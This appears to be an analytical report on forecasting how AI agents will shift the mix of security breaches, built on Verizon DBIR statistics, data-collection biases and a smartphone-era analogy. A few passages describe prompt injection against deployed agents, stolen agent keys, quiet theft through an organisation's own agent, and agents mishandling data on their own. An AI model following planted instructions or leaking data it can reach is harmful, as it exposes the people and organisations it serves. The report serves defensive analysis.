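# Forecasting how AI agents will change the mix of security breaches

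## What the breach mix is and where AI agents enter it

The breach mix is the share of recorded data breaches in a given period that falls to each route or cause, such as a software flaw the victim had not fixed, a stolen password, or an employee talked into letting the intruder in. Security teams plan their spending around this mix. It shifts when organisations adopt new technology, because the technology gives intruders new things to attack and sometimes new tools to attack with.

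AI agents are the latest such technology. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with tools, accounts or code, whereas a chatbot only returns an answer. Forecasting how agents will change the breach mix requires a measurement of the mix from before they had much effect on it. The US telecommunications company Verizon publishes the longest-running measurement, the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), which reached its 19th edition in 2026.

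### Incidents, breaches and VERIS

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which analysts classed more than 22,000 as breaches. An incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Flooding a website with traffic until it goes down is an incident but usually not a breach, because the attackers take no data.

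The requirement that a breach be "confirmed" greatly affects how many cases of lost or stolen equipment count. The 2026 edition records 525 such incidents but counts only 88 as breaches, while Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) counted 122 of 149. The share probably fell partly because many victims could not establish whether anyone had opened the files.

Almost a hundred organisations supply cases to the DBIR, among them forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and they do not all describe a break-in in the same terms. Verizon therefore translates every case into VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. A VERIS record has four parts. The actor is whoever caused the event: an outsider, an insider or a business partner. The action is what the actor did, the asset is what the actor did it to (a server, a laptop, a person), and the attribute is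 which of confidentiality, integrity and availability suffered. Actions fall into seven categories:

- hacking, which means getting past a system's security controls
- malware, or malicious software
- social, which means deceiving or pressuring people
- misuse of access that the organisation itself granted
- physical acts such as theft and tampering
- error
- environmental events such as floods and power failures

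The Queensland state government in Australia uses the same scheme for its incident reports. Its *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) limits the misuse category to parties that already have some trust, while the error category includes anything that someone does, or fails to do, by mistake.

A single breach often contains several actions. A criminal who tricks a clerk into opening an attachment and then installs ransomware adds one case to the social category and one to malware, so the 2026 percentages for hacking (64% of breaches), malware (63%) and social (21%) add up to well over 100%. VERIS also has no field for the order of events, so the DBIR analysts work out the first action separately to show how intruders get in. Verizon says on the project's public page that it is considering adding sequencing in a future version 2.0.

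### The starting figures

The initial access vector is the first known step by which an intruder got in. The 2026 edition covers incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and its figures are the baseline for any forecast about agents. Each count below is a share multiplied by the number of breaches in that edition's sample, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| First known step | 2025 edition, share | 2025 edition, count | 2026 edition, share | 2026 edition, count |
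|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 20% | 2,000 | 31% | 6,200 |
| Phishing | about 15% | 1,500 | 16% | 3,200 |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 2,200 | 13% | 2,600 |
| Pretexting | not listed | n/a | 6% | 1,200 |
| All breaches in the sample | 100% | 9,900 | 100% | 19,900 |

Credential abuse means getting in with a stolen, guessed or reused password, key or token. Phishing deceives the victim with a message that they act on alone, while in pretexting the attacker keeps up an invented story live, often by telephone, as the victim decides what to do. Verizon added pretexting to the list only in 2026, which explains part of the fall in credential abuse. Under the old list, credential abuse would have been 16%.

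These percentages exclude about 2,600 breaches, roughly one in nine, that were caused by error or insider misuse, since nobody had to break in. Exploited flaws would account for about 27% of all breaches, rather than 31%. The four routes add up to only 66% because the published chart shows selected routes, so a forecaster has to leave room for the other third.

The baseline also varies by industry. According to Verizon, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 38% of manufacturing breaches and 20% of healthcare breaches, while phishing accounted for 22% of breaches in education. A hospital that plans around the global average is therefore preparing for a different mix of attacks from the one it faces.

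### Shares and counts

The row for credential abuse holds a trap. Its share fell from 22% to 13%, and the number of such breaches in the sample rose from about 2,200 to about 2,600. Both statements are true, because the sample doubled in size while credential abuse grew by only a fifth. In general:

new share = old share × (growth of the route ÷ growth of all breaches)

Credential abuse's share therefore fell from 22% to 13% (22% × 1.19 ÷ 2.01). A route loses share whenever it grows more slowly than the total, even if it is growing fast. The larger total is weak evidence that breaches became more common, because Verizon took on new contributors and collected more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, so much of the doubling reflects better collection.

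Under this formula, if agents made every route twice as productive for attackers, the number of breaches would double but the mix would stay the same. The mix changes only when some routes are affected more than others, so a forecast that agents will cause many more breaches is not enough to predict shares. A route can also gain share without any increase in attacks through it, because defenders have closed off another route.

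### First step and any step

Credential abuse was the first known step in 13% of breaches and appeared somewhere in the chain of events in 39%, more than any other route. About two in three breaches that involved it therefore began some other way. For example, an intruder might exploit a flaw in a company's remote-access server, copy the passwords stored there, and use them to log in to the file server that holds the data. The analysts record the exploited flaw as the initial access vector, but still count the breach towards the 39%.

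Breaches began with an exploited software flaw in 31% of cases and involved one at any point in 32%, though the two figures come from slightly different sets of breaches. Intruders mostly use software flaws to get in and passwords to move around inside.

First-step shares add up to 100%, so one route's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Any-step shares overlap, so they can all rise together. A forecast that "credential abuse will grow" could therefore be right on one measure and wrong on the other in the same year.

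The first known step may not be how the breach began. Responders sometimes find that an intruder logged in with a valid password but never learn how the intruder got it. As Verizon pointed out in the 2025 edition, the password may have come from an earlier phishing message that nobody noticed, or that reached the employee somewhere the organisation could not see. These cases are recorded as credential abuse, so some of that 13% probably began with phishing.

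### Three places for an agent

In a breach, an agent can be the attacker's way in, the attacker's tool, or the cause of harm when there is no attacker. The table above has no separate row for any of these.

An intruder can get in through a deployed agent, meaning one run by, or on behalf of, the organisation that suffers the breach. For example, a company might give an agent access to its email and customer records so that it can answer queries. An intruder can steal the key the agent uses to log in, or use prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or web page so that the agent reads it and follows it as an instruction.

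An AI agent that works across several online services needs keys to them, and attackers have already stolen such keys from ordinary connected software. In 2025 they obtained OAuth tokens from Drift, an application made by Salesloft. These tokens let one online service act in another on a user's behalf without the password, and the attackers used them to copy data that Drift's customers kept with Salesforce, a supplier of business software. Verizon advises special attention to service and machine accounts because it expects AI agents to run on them. It also reports that organisations were slow to fix existing accounts in one set of suppliers' cloud systems, taking almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions that a scan had found.

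If someone steals an agent's key, analysts will presumably record credential abuse, so agents could raise that category's 13% share without any new route appearing in the data. Prompt injection is harder to classify because VERIS defines social actions as ones that exploit people, and the DBIR's description of the "person" asset jokingly excludes AI chatbots. Hacking seems the nearest fit, but two careful analysts could code the same case differently.

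An attacker-run agent carries out some or all of an attack for an intruder. For the 2026 edition, Verizon worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to examine the records of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques. Some asked for code, and others had the model carry out the step as an agent. Among the techniques for getting in, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. These figures don't measure how often the help worked.

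Here too, breach records list what the attacker did but seldom what tool they used. A flaw that an agent finds and exploits in an afternoon adds one case to the exploited-flaw row, the same as a flaw that took a person a month. Victims can rarely tell from their own logs whether an agent did the work, so the evidence usually has to come from elsewhere, such as the company whose model the attacker used.

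AI agents can also cause harm without an attacker. A deployed agent might attach one customer's file to another customer's email, or make a private storage folder public while repairing something else. Either is a breach if an outsider receives the data, but an agent that deletes a database causes an incident, not a breach. VERIS has no actor category for software (its internal actors are employees, contractors and other staff), so these mishaps would most naturally be coded as errors by whoever ran the agent. The baseline excludes errors, so such mishaps could multiply without changing any of the four initial access figures. A forecaster would have to look for them in a separate DBIR series, Miscellaneous Errors, which made up 8% of breaches in the 2026 edition.

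### How many organisations run agents

The number of breaches that deployed agents cause or admit depends partly on how many organisations use them. The best recent figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported that their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was 22%, essentially unchanged.

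The 40% does not represent every organisation that might suffer a breach. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, reports that only 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. The 18% counts all firms equally regardless of size, and the Census survey came some months earlier, so the two results are compatible. Agents are concentrated in large organisations, and breaches through deployed agents should appear there first.

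Attacker-run agents have no such limit. A company that has never bought an agent can lose its data to an intruder who uses one.

### The question for a forecaster

A forecast of the breach mix should state which shares will change, by how much and by when. To be checkable, it has to name a DBIR edition, a base and a measure. A purely illustrative example is that in the 2028 edition, credential abuse will be the first known step in 18% of breaches that did not come from error or misuse. Each edition covers the twelve months ending on 31 October, so if Verizon keeps to this practice, the 2027 edition will cover a period that has already ended, and the 2028 edition will cover the year to October 2027.

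Forecasters also have to allow for changes in the mix that agents did not cause. Exploited flaws gained 11 percentage points in a single edition of Verizon's report and replaced credential theft as the top category for the first time in that report's history. Help Net Security noted in *Verizon DBIR* (2026) that the data behind that change predate the surge in AI-assisted hunting for flaws. The mix can evidently shift that much in a year with little help from agents, so an agent effect of only a few points would be hard to detect from one edition to the next.

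## What breach datasets count and miss

The percentages in the DBIR describe only the breaches that reached Verizon, which are an unrepresentative sample of all breaches. Changes in which breaches reach Verizon have probably moved some of these figures by more than ten percentage points over the last three editions. A forecaster needs to account for this effect before attributing a change in the mix to AI agents.

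### From a break-in to a percentage

After an intruder copies a clinic's patient records, several more things must happen before the theft counts toward a DBIR percentage. At each step, some kinds of breach drop out more often than others.

The DBIR breach figures include only attacks that succeeded, as the one on the clinic did. They leave out attempts that a filter or an alert employee stopped, so a route can disappear from the mix even if attackers try it as often as before.

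Somebody also has to notice a breach before a dataset can count it. Ransomware gangs often reveal breaches themselves by posting their victims' names online to press them for money. In Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report, disclosure by the attacker made up 96% of recorded discovery methods. Once the analysts set those cases aside, they had only 204 breaches left for studying how victims find out. Intruders who take data quietly and never ask for a ransom don't announce what they did. Theft through a company's own AI agent could easily be this quiet, since the agent already has permission to read whatever it hands over.

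Whether anyone then reports the breach depends a lot on the law. Verizon (2025) noted in a press release that 29% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa originated inside the organisation, against 1% in the Asia-Pacific region. European data protection law makes organisations notify regulators of many breaches as minor as a misdirected email, while a company elsewhere may tell nobody. Differences in how careful employees are surely don't explain a gap this large. Verizon similarly warns about comparing industries, which face different reporting rules and levels of outside scrutiny.

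A report of the theft also has to reach one of the contributors. Some record their cases directly in VERIS, while others send spreadsheets that Verizon converts. Contributors leave out anything that could identify the victim. This protects the clinic but makes it hard to tell whether its insurer and its forensic firm have both reported the same theft.

Verizon applies a quality filter last. An incident normally needs at least seven recorded details, spread over 34 possible fields, but confirmed breaches are exempt from that rule. A breach must still have a known action category, such as hacking or error, so the clinic's case drops out if investigators never worked out what happened. The theft must also fall within the edition's twelve months and harm an organisation, so ransomware on somebody's home laptop doesn't count.

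A breach record that makes it into a dataset can still have blanks. The DBIR analysts treat "unknown" as unmeasured and leave the record out when a question depends on that field. This is reasonable, but the blanks are not random. In the 2025 edition, Verizon did not know the victim's size in 8,602 of 12,195 breaches. Ransomware featured in 88% of breaches at small organisations and 39% of those at large ones, or roughly 78% of all breaches where the size was known, compared with 44% across the whole dataset. Evidently the analysts are more likely to know the victim's size when ransomware is involved, probably because the gang has published the name and anyone can look the company up. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of ransomware's share of breaches at small organisations in general.

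Verizon reports ransomware in 48% of breaches. Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk specialist, explains in an appendix to the 2026 edition that such percentages apply only to organisations that suffered a breach, detected it, and reported it or had someone else report it. To estimate its own risk of a recorded ransomware breach, a company has to multiply the 48% by its chance of ending up in that group. If that chance were 5% a year (an illustrative number), its risk would be 2.4% a year.

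He also warns against assuming that the victims in the sample had unusually bad security. Some were easy targets, others had decent defences and bad luck, and a few faced determined and skilled attackers. He suggests starting with the DBIR figure and adjusting it with the organisation's own evidence, above all its attack history and penetration test results.

For a forecast of shares, the effect of all these steps comes down to one line:

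recorded share = true share × (capture rate of the route ÷ average capture rate)

The capture rate for a route is the proportion of real breaches through it that end up in the dataset. Nobody knows these rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all real breaches came through deployed agents, and that these breaches were a third as likely as the average breach to be noticed and reported. They would make up about 3% of the dataset. Their share would also grow if companies got better at spotting them, even if no more of them occurred.

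### When the categories change

Part of the fall in credential abuse from 22% to 13% came from a change in how the DBIR classifies breaches. Pretexting often leads straight to a stolen or reset password. For example, a caller poses as a locked-out employee, the help desk resets the account, and the caller logs in. Until 2026 the DBIR's list of first steps had no entry for pretexting, so a case like this could appear as credential abuse. Under the old list, credential abuse would have been 16%, so the new entry accounts for three of the nine percentage points lost.

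The year before, Verizon had made a different change by allowing each breach only one first step. Some complicated breaches had previously counted under both exploited flaws and stolen credentials. The change retroactively cut the 2024 edition's figure for credentials from 38% to 31%. Both changes affect any trend line drawn from the reports.

| DBIR edition | Credential abuse, as first printed | Credential abuse, on the 2025 edition's rules |
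|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38% | 31% |
| 2025 | 22% | 22% |
| 2026 | 13% | 16% |

The published figures for credential abuse fall by 25 points in two years. If the counting rules are held constant, the drop is still a large 15 points, but a forecaster who extended the published trend would predict a figure close to zero by the 2027 edition.

Pretexting goes from "not listed" to 6%, which makes it look like a new threat, but the 6% by itself is no evidence of growth. Verizon explains that pretexting's overall percentage was about the same as the year before, and that it was listed because several high-profile ransomware attacks started that way. The same edition also reports a substantial increase in pretexting as a way in. Both can be true if pretexting moved towards the start of attacks in which it would have played some part anyway.

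Other measures have shifted for similar reasons. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* put the "human element", breaches that depended on a person making a mistake or falling for a trick, at 68%. A year later, Verizon revised that figure to 61% because its analysts had moved extortion without encryption out of the social category and back under ransomware. Network devices, which include routers and firewalls, were the target in 0.3% of breaches in the 2025 edition as printed. Verizon then recoded some remote-access equipment from servers to network devices, which raised the 2025 figure to 1.5%, and reported 5% for 2026. The recoding explains little of the rise, which is clear only because Verizon published the 2025 figure on the new basis.

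AI agents could well cause the next change of this kind. If VERIS adds a category for prompt injection, that category will go from nothing to a visible share of breaches in a single edition, and it will include cases that would otherwise have been counted as hacking or credential abuse. A forecaster would then need a figure like the 16% for credential abuse to compare editions before and after the change.

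### When the contributors change

The number of breaches in the DBIR rose from 10,626 in the 2024 edition to 12,195 in 2025 and 22,624 in 2026. Verizon says part of the last increase came from bulk collection, which also included espionage campaigns and ransomware gang activity.

Bulk collection can change the mix of breaches in a dataset as well as the total. In a typical campaign, one group finds a flaw in a widely used product and uses it to break into hundreds of organisations. If analysts add the whole campaign to the dataset, they add hundreds of breaches with the same first step.

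This could account for the headline finding of the 2026 edition, the rise of exploited flaws from 20% to 31%. An illustrative calculation with round numbers shows how. Take 12,000 breaches of the type that Verizon was already collecting, and suppose that exploited flaws still began 20% of them, or 2,400. Add 10,000 breaches from the new sources. For exploited flaws to reach 31% of the combined 22,000, they must have begun 6,820 breaches in all, which leaves 4,420 for the new sources, or about 44%. (Using only the breaches for which the DBIR reports a first step, about 9,900 and 19,900, the answer is 42%.)

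Under those assumptions the whole rise comes from the added cases, and nothing changed for the organisations that Verizon was covering before. This is a possibility and not a finding. Verizon has not published the first steps for old and new sources separately, and without that split the same 31% fits many different histories:

| Exploited flaws among earlier-type cases | Exploited flaws among added cases needed to reach 31% overall |
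|---|---|
| 20% (no real rise) | 44% |
| 25% (about half the rise is real) | 38% |
| 31% (all of the rise is real) | 31% |

A 44% rate in the added cases is plausible. In Verizon's 2025 edition, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 70% of espionage breaches. Espionage is unlikely to be the main explanation for 2026, though, because its share of complex intrusions, the DBIR's largest group of breaches, halved from 24% to 12%. Extortion campaigns built around a single flaw are a more likely explanation. However, the share of breaches involving exploited flaws had already risen in the two previous editions, and organisations had more flaws under active attack to repair in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that some of the rise is real.

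Part of the rise in exploited flaws in Verizon's 2025 edition may reflect a change in who contributed data. Espionage-motivated breaches rose by 163% to reach 17% in that edition, and Verizon attributed this partly to changes among its contributors. Suppose, as an extreme case, that those changes explained the whole increase. The analysts knew the motive in 8,045 breaches, so 17% is about 1,370 cases, and returning to the earlier share of about 6.5% means removing roughly 900 of them. If 70% of those 900 began with an exploited flaw, the breaches that started this way fall from about 1,980 out of 9,900 (20%) to about 1,350 out of 9,000 (15%), almost exactly the previous edition's share. The true effect was presumably smaller, since Verizon attributed only part of the increase to contributors. Still, a forecaster can't treat the shares of 15%, 20% and 31% in successive editions as directly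 comparable.

Analysts also choose how many of the available records to include. Leak sites make ransomware victims easy to collect, so Verizon's 2025 report used only a sample of those records because the full set would have far outnumbered everything else. The 44% share it gave for ransomware therefore depends partly on the sample size Verizon chose. The 2026 report still warned that ransomware could be overrepresented.

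Some of the gangs' claims may also be false. Verizon's 2026 team matched the victims that gangs had advertised against payments into known criminal cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, about 9% of advertised victims had paid, compared with 31% of victims in ransomware cases with a known outcome. Verizon takes the gap as a sign that a significant part of the advertised lists could be invented, since gangs repost old breaches and make up new ones to look more successful. Victims who pay quickly may also never appear on the lists, which would widen the gap. A dataset that relies on leak sites will therefore overrepresent victims who refused to pay, and may include some who were never attacked.

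New contributors can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. Using the same sources for both years, Verizon found that the median ransom paid fell by about 7%, from $150,000 in 2024 to $139,875 in 2025. But its 2025 edition had given the 2024 median as $115,000, so comparing that figure with the 2025 median in the 2026 edition would show a rise of about a fifth. The 2024 median changed because several firms that negotiate ransoms or trace payments had begun contributing data, which enlarged the 2024 sample from 351 payments to 2,027.

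### The rise and fall of employee error

The DBIR's Miscellaneous Errors category covers breaches caused by mistakes such as sending data to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet. It made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Fewer mistakes probably don't explain all of that drop.

The DBIR included 2,671 such breaches in its 2024 edition, 1,449 in 2025 and 1,750 in 2026. The share fell to its lowest in 2026 even though the count rose, because the rest of the dataset grew faster.

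The high 2024 figure for errors was about five times the previous year's. Verizon had just added several contributors that receive legally required breach notifications. These bodies hear about mistakes such as a letter posted to the wrong address, which forensic firms are rarely hired to investigate. With the new sources, ordinary users' share of errors rose from 20% to 87% in one edition, while system administrators' share fell from 46% to 11%. When the category shrank in 2025, Verizon said the likely cause was a change in its mix of contributors and doubted that people had become more careful.

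Verizon concluded from the 2024 surge that errors are more common than news coverage and forensic casework suggest. So the 25% figure may be closer than the 8% figure to the true share across all breaches, even though the 8% is newer and comes from twice as many cases.

If mishaps by organisations' own agents added two percentage points to this category by the 2028 edition, one national regulator joining or leaving the project could completely hide the increase, or produce the same increase with no real change in breaches.

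### Stated precision and delay

The DBIR prints a margin of error, and Verizon gives it as plus or minus 0.9 percentage points for breaches in 2026. The usual formula for such a margin, at the 95% confidence level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share and n the number of cases. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and with 22,624 breaches it comes to about 0.65 points, so the printed figure is on the cautious side.

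The margin-of-error formula gives the amount by which a percentage would vary across repeated random samples of all the world's breaches. The analysts instead used a convenience sample, as they state in their methodology appendix, and they don't claim that it represents all breaches. Adding pretexting to the list changed the figure for credential abuse by three points, more than three times the printed margin, and giving each breach a single first step changed it by seven. The change of contributors in 2025 seems to have accounted for most of a 13-point fall in errors. A larger sample doesn't reduce these effects, and in 2026 the sample nearly doubled through the kind of collection that could have skewed it.

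The margin of error is still useful as a lower limit on the uncertainty. A change of half a point between editions is not evidence of a real change, even if the contributors and categories stayed the same.

Verizon also warns of what it calls confirmation bias. Its team searches the whole dataset for patterns, so it has no unused data left to test whether a pattern is real. A forecast written before an edition appears avoids this problem, which is a good reason to make one even though the data for scoring it is imperfect.

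The data are also old by the time anyone reads them. The 2026 edition covers a twelve-month period and came out in spring 2026, when its cases were about six to 18 months old. In December 2026, with the next edition still months away, they are between 13 and 25 months old. Deployed agents became much more common in large companies during that time, according to the McKinsey survey, and the figures cannot include any of the breaches that followed.

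Slow discovery probably lengthens the delay further for some routes. In the 2025 edition, breaches that the attackers did not announce had gone undetected for a median of 24 days. If a victim discovers an October 2025 theft the following spring, it is too late for that year's collection, which runs for about two months. Recent data will therefore miss a larger share of breaches through routes that are harder to detect.

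In February 2026, Verizon drafted a passage for the DBIR on using AI to find software flaws. It had to update the passage about two months later, after AI companies had released much stronger models. Verizon concedes that an annual report struggles to keep up with the speed of AI development.

### Other counts of the same problem

Comparing datasets that select incidents differently is one way to judge how much the selection matters. M-Trends, the annual report from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, covers only intrusions that Mandiant's consultants investigated. These customers have had a serious intrusion and can afford specialists, so the sample has few misdirected emails and many skilled attackers.

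The 2025 editions of M-Trends and the DBIR can be fairly compared because they cover nearly the same period, calendar year 2024 for Mandiant's M-Trends and the twelve months to October 2024 for Verizon's DBIR. Mandiant found that 33% of the intrusions whose starting point it could identify began with exploited flaws, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with email phishing. In Verizon's data, the shares were 20% for exploited flaws, 22% for credentials and about 15% for phishing. Since the previous editions, the share for exploited flaws had fallen from 38% in M-Trends but risen from about 15% in the DBIR.

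Differences in definition explain some of the gap between Mandiant's figures and the DBIR's. Mandiant has a separate entry for prior compromise, where one group of intruders takes over access that another group had gained. A DBIR analyst would have to put the same case under whatever first step was known, often a stolen password. But the gap in exploited flaws is too wide for definitions alone to explain, and who gets counted probably matters more. One hint is that the DBIR figure rose to 31%, close to Mandiant's, in the edition for which Verizon collected more cases from big campaigns.

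For IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach, about 600 of them for the 2025 edition, and estimates what each breach cost. The study records the route that the victim believes the breach took. Phishing came first at 16%, followed by compromise through a supplier at 15%. Exploited flaws, which lead both of the other rankings in their latest comparable form, were not in the top two. IBM lists malicious insiders alongside outside attackers, whereas the DBIR's first-step figures exclude insider misuse. IBM also counts a supplier as a route, while Verizon records third-party involvement separately, so a breach can count both as an exploited flaw and as a supplier's failure. Verizon recorded third-party involvement in 48% of breaches in 2026.

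In 2025 reports covering overlapping periods, Mandiant ranked exploited flaws as the most common route into breached organisations, Verizon ranked credential abuse first, and IBM ranked phishing first. A forecast that "phishing will be the leading cause of breaches" could therefore come true or fail depending on whose count is used.

Regulators, unlike Verizon, can rely on a legal duty to report breaches. Spain's data protection authority received 2,765 notifications of personal data breaches in 2025. That is about an eighth of the number in the whole DBIR, which draws on 145 countries, and suggests that the DBIR misses many breaches. But victims often have to notify the regulator before they know how the intruder got in, and regulators are more interested in the people affected than in the method of entry. The duty to notify also doesn't cover breaches that involve no personal data, such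 as the theft of a company's designs.

Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million, and operators of certain critical infrastructure, to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. Australia's Department of Home Affairs explains, in an account printed by Verizon, that only a payment triggers the duty. The Australian figures will therefore cover victims who paid, while ransomware gangs' leak sites mostly show victims who didn't. Neither group is representative of ransomware victims in general, so a dataset's findings will depend on which group it relies on.

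The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, publishes data on US breaches more quickly. Its *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) covered the first half of 2025 and came out that July, when its newest cases were weeks old. The center counted 1,348 incidents caused by cyberattacks in that period, the overwhelming majority of the breaches it recorded. It has since dropped its first- and third-quarter reports and now publishes twice a year.

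When criminals repackage and recirculate old data, it can look like a new breach. The Identity Theft Resource Center now puts such data in a separate category, "previously compromised data." Some of it already has a breach notice, and the rest is of unknown origin. The DBIR has the same problem with gangs that repost old victims. The problem may get worse, because attackers could use AI agents for the tedious work of assembling a plausible "new" leak from old ones.

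## How smartphones changed breaches

Smartphones are a useful first comparison for AI agents because security companies made dated forecasts about them that can now be scored. Between about 2010 and 2014, they usually predicted that criminals would infect employees' phones with malware to reach company data.

### The forecasts

McAfee, an antivirus company, expected attacks on mobile devices to escalate rapidly in 2011 and corporate data to be at very high risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Geolocation, Mobile, and Apple Top McAfee's List of Emerging Threats for 2011* (2010). Its researchers reasoned that businesses were adopting phones quickly while mobile networks remained fragile and encryption lagged. In a passage quoted in Security Magazine's *McAfee Says Expect Mobile Security Threats in 2011*, they admitted that the attacks they kept expecting "never quite seem to happen", but still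 called 2011 a turning point.

Georgia Tech's *Emerging Cyber Threats Report 2012* (2011) warned that phones could carry attacks into otherwise well-protected systems. In one contributor's hypothetical example, a nuclear facility's control system has no link to the corporate network, but a worker plugs a phone into one of its computers to charge it, and malware spreads from the phone to the computer.

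The numbers behind such forecasts were mostly counts of malware samples, the distinct malicious files that a security company has collected. Juniper Networks (2013), which makes network equipment, counted 276,259 malicious apps in March 2013, up 614% in a year. Trend Micro (2012), an antivirus company, forecast that malicious and high-risk Android apps would grow from 350,000 at the end of 2012 to 1 million in 2013, and suggested they might be the year's most serious threat.

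Trend Micro's forecast of the count was correct. Its *Malicious and High-Risk Android Apps Hit 1 Million* (2013) reported that the total had passed 1 million with three months of the year left, and the year ended with more than 1.3 million. But these apps were poorly suited to breaking into companies. Trend Micro classed 80% of the first million as malicious, and two-thirds of those signed phones up to expensive services without the owner's consent. Text-message fraud made up a similar share of Juniper's collection, about three-quarters, according to Silicon UK's *Mobile Malware Sees ‘Exponential’ 614 Percent Growth* (2013). This fraud left phone owners with unexpected bills, and their employers lost nothing.

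### Verizon's test

Verizon's analysts had seen few phones in years of breach records, and audiences kept asking why. For the *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report*, they examined the question using about six months of data from Verizon Wireless, the company's mobile network, which had tens of millions of devices.

The analysts initially found hundreds of thousands of malware infections on Android phones, but most of this software showed unwanted adverts or wasted the phone's resources. Once they had removed the low-grade malware, an average of 0.03% of smartphones a week carried anything more serious. They also found that 95% of malware types appeared for less than a month. Most of the suspicious activity on iPhones consisted of failed attacks designed for Android.

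The 0.03% does not fit Verizon's own count. In iTnews' *Mobile security threat 'overstated'*, Marc Spitler, who co-wrote the report, put the number at around 100 devices a week, and the weekly counts in Verizon's chart reached only about 150. But 0.03% of even 20 million phones would be 6,000. The percentage is probably wrong, since the chart and the interview agree. Someone may have converted a fraction to a percentage twice, which would inflate the figure a hundredfold.

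Other companies' estimates also varied about a hundredfold, largely because they counted different things. *Mobile Malware*, McNamee's 2015 presentation for the telecoms equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, compares several of them. Damballa, a security firm that monitored nearly half of US mobile data traffic, looked for phones that contacted known malicious domains. It found 9,688 among roughly 150 million devices in a month, according to SecurityWeek.

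| Who measured | What they counted | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Alcatel-Lucent | Any unwanted software, including on Windows PCs connected to mobile networks | 0.68% |
| Google | US phones with a potentially harmful app installed | about 0.4% |
| Verizon, as printed | Serious malware, per week | 0.03% |
| Damballa | Contact with a blacklisted domain in one month | 0.0064% |
| Verizon, from its weekly count | Serious malware, per week | under 0.001% |

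None of these rates measures breaches. Verizon concluded that mobile devices were "not a preferred vector in data breaches" mainly because phones seldom appeared in its breach records. That year's edition covered 2,122 confirmed breaches, so a hypothetical ten breaches involving phones would have been less than 0.5% of the total. Jay Jacobs, another author, told TechCentral.ie that his team had looked for phones in the breach data and had not seen them (*Verizon data breach report finds no mobile malware*, 2015).

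A carrier cannot see the traffic of a phone on office Wi-Fi, though, and filters miss malware that nobody has identified yet. Aaron Cockerill of Lookout, a mobile security company, argued in Dark Reading's *Survey Shows Surprisingly High Number Of Breaches Via Mobile* (2015) that reports like Verizon's might miss highly targeted attacks. Lookout had commissioned a survey of 100 executives, mostly at large companies, and 74% said their organisation had suffered a data breach through mobile devices.

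Spitler replied that phones were still absent from the chains of events in the 2015 incidents Verizon had recorded so far. This answers most of the objection, because the breach records come largely from investigators rather than the phone network. If targeted attacks on phones had led to large thefts, investigators tracing those thefts should sometimes have found the phone. The reply is weaker where nobody examined the phone, because a password stolen from it would probably be recorded as credential abuse of unknown origin.

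The survey is weak evidence for the other side because Lookout sells protection against mobile attacks, and 28% of the executives blamed apps that send or access sensitive data, which can happen without an intruder.

Craig Shumard, a former security chief at the insurer Cigna, raised a different objection in CIO's *Are some reading the Verizon breach report's mobile section all wrong* (2015). He agreed that mobile malware was not a company's top priority, but pointed out that infection rates ignore apps with exploitable flaws. A flaw that nobody exploits does not cause breaches, however. His stronger point concerned the adware that Verizon filtered out as a nuisance. It often copied contacts and other personal information from phones that people also used for work, and few companies would have noticed or reported that.

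### Why phones were a poor way in

Phones were harder to exploit than PCs. On a typical PC, a malicious program could read most of the files its user could read. Phone systems isolated each app, so a malicious game could not simply open the messages in the mail app. By 2015, all four main mobile operating systems had built-in app isolation and encryption, according to Gartner's *Mobile Security Threats and Trends 2015*.

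App stores also kept out much of the malware. Apple approved each app before release and Google scanned submissions with a system called Bouncer, so people who stayed within the official stores greatly reduced their risk, as Damballa explained in CIO's *Mobile malware infections may be overhyped*. However, McNamee cited a survey of 130,000 free apps in Google's store in early 2014 that found malware in about one in 700. Android also let people install apps from anywhere, which helps explain why iPhones accounted for so few infections.

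Cockerill's explanation was that attackers follow valuable data, and company data was only starting to move onto phones. Where the data was stored probably mattered less than he thought. In Lookout's survey, 82% of the executives said employees could already reach most corporate data from their mobile devices. Even if much of that data stayed on company servers, an attacker who controlled a phone could have used the phone to reach it.

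Attackers also had cheaper options. Ten software flaws, most of them more than a decade old, accounted for almost 97% of the exploits Verizon observed in 2014. Email worked well too. In April 2015, Dark Reading reported Verizon's finding that nearly a quarter of recipients opened phishing messages and 11% clicked on the attachments. The chance that at least one of ten recipients falls for a message is

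1 − (1 − p)^10

where p is the chance that any one of them does. With p just under a quarter, this gives more than 90%, the figure Verizon published. That is the chance that somebody opens the message. For clicking on the attachment, the step that usually does the damage, p is 11% and the result is 69%. Even so, an attacker with a two-in-three chance of success from ten emails had little reason to develop malware for phones.

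### Calls and texts

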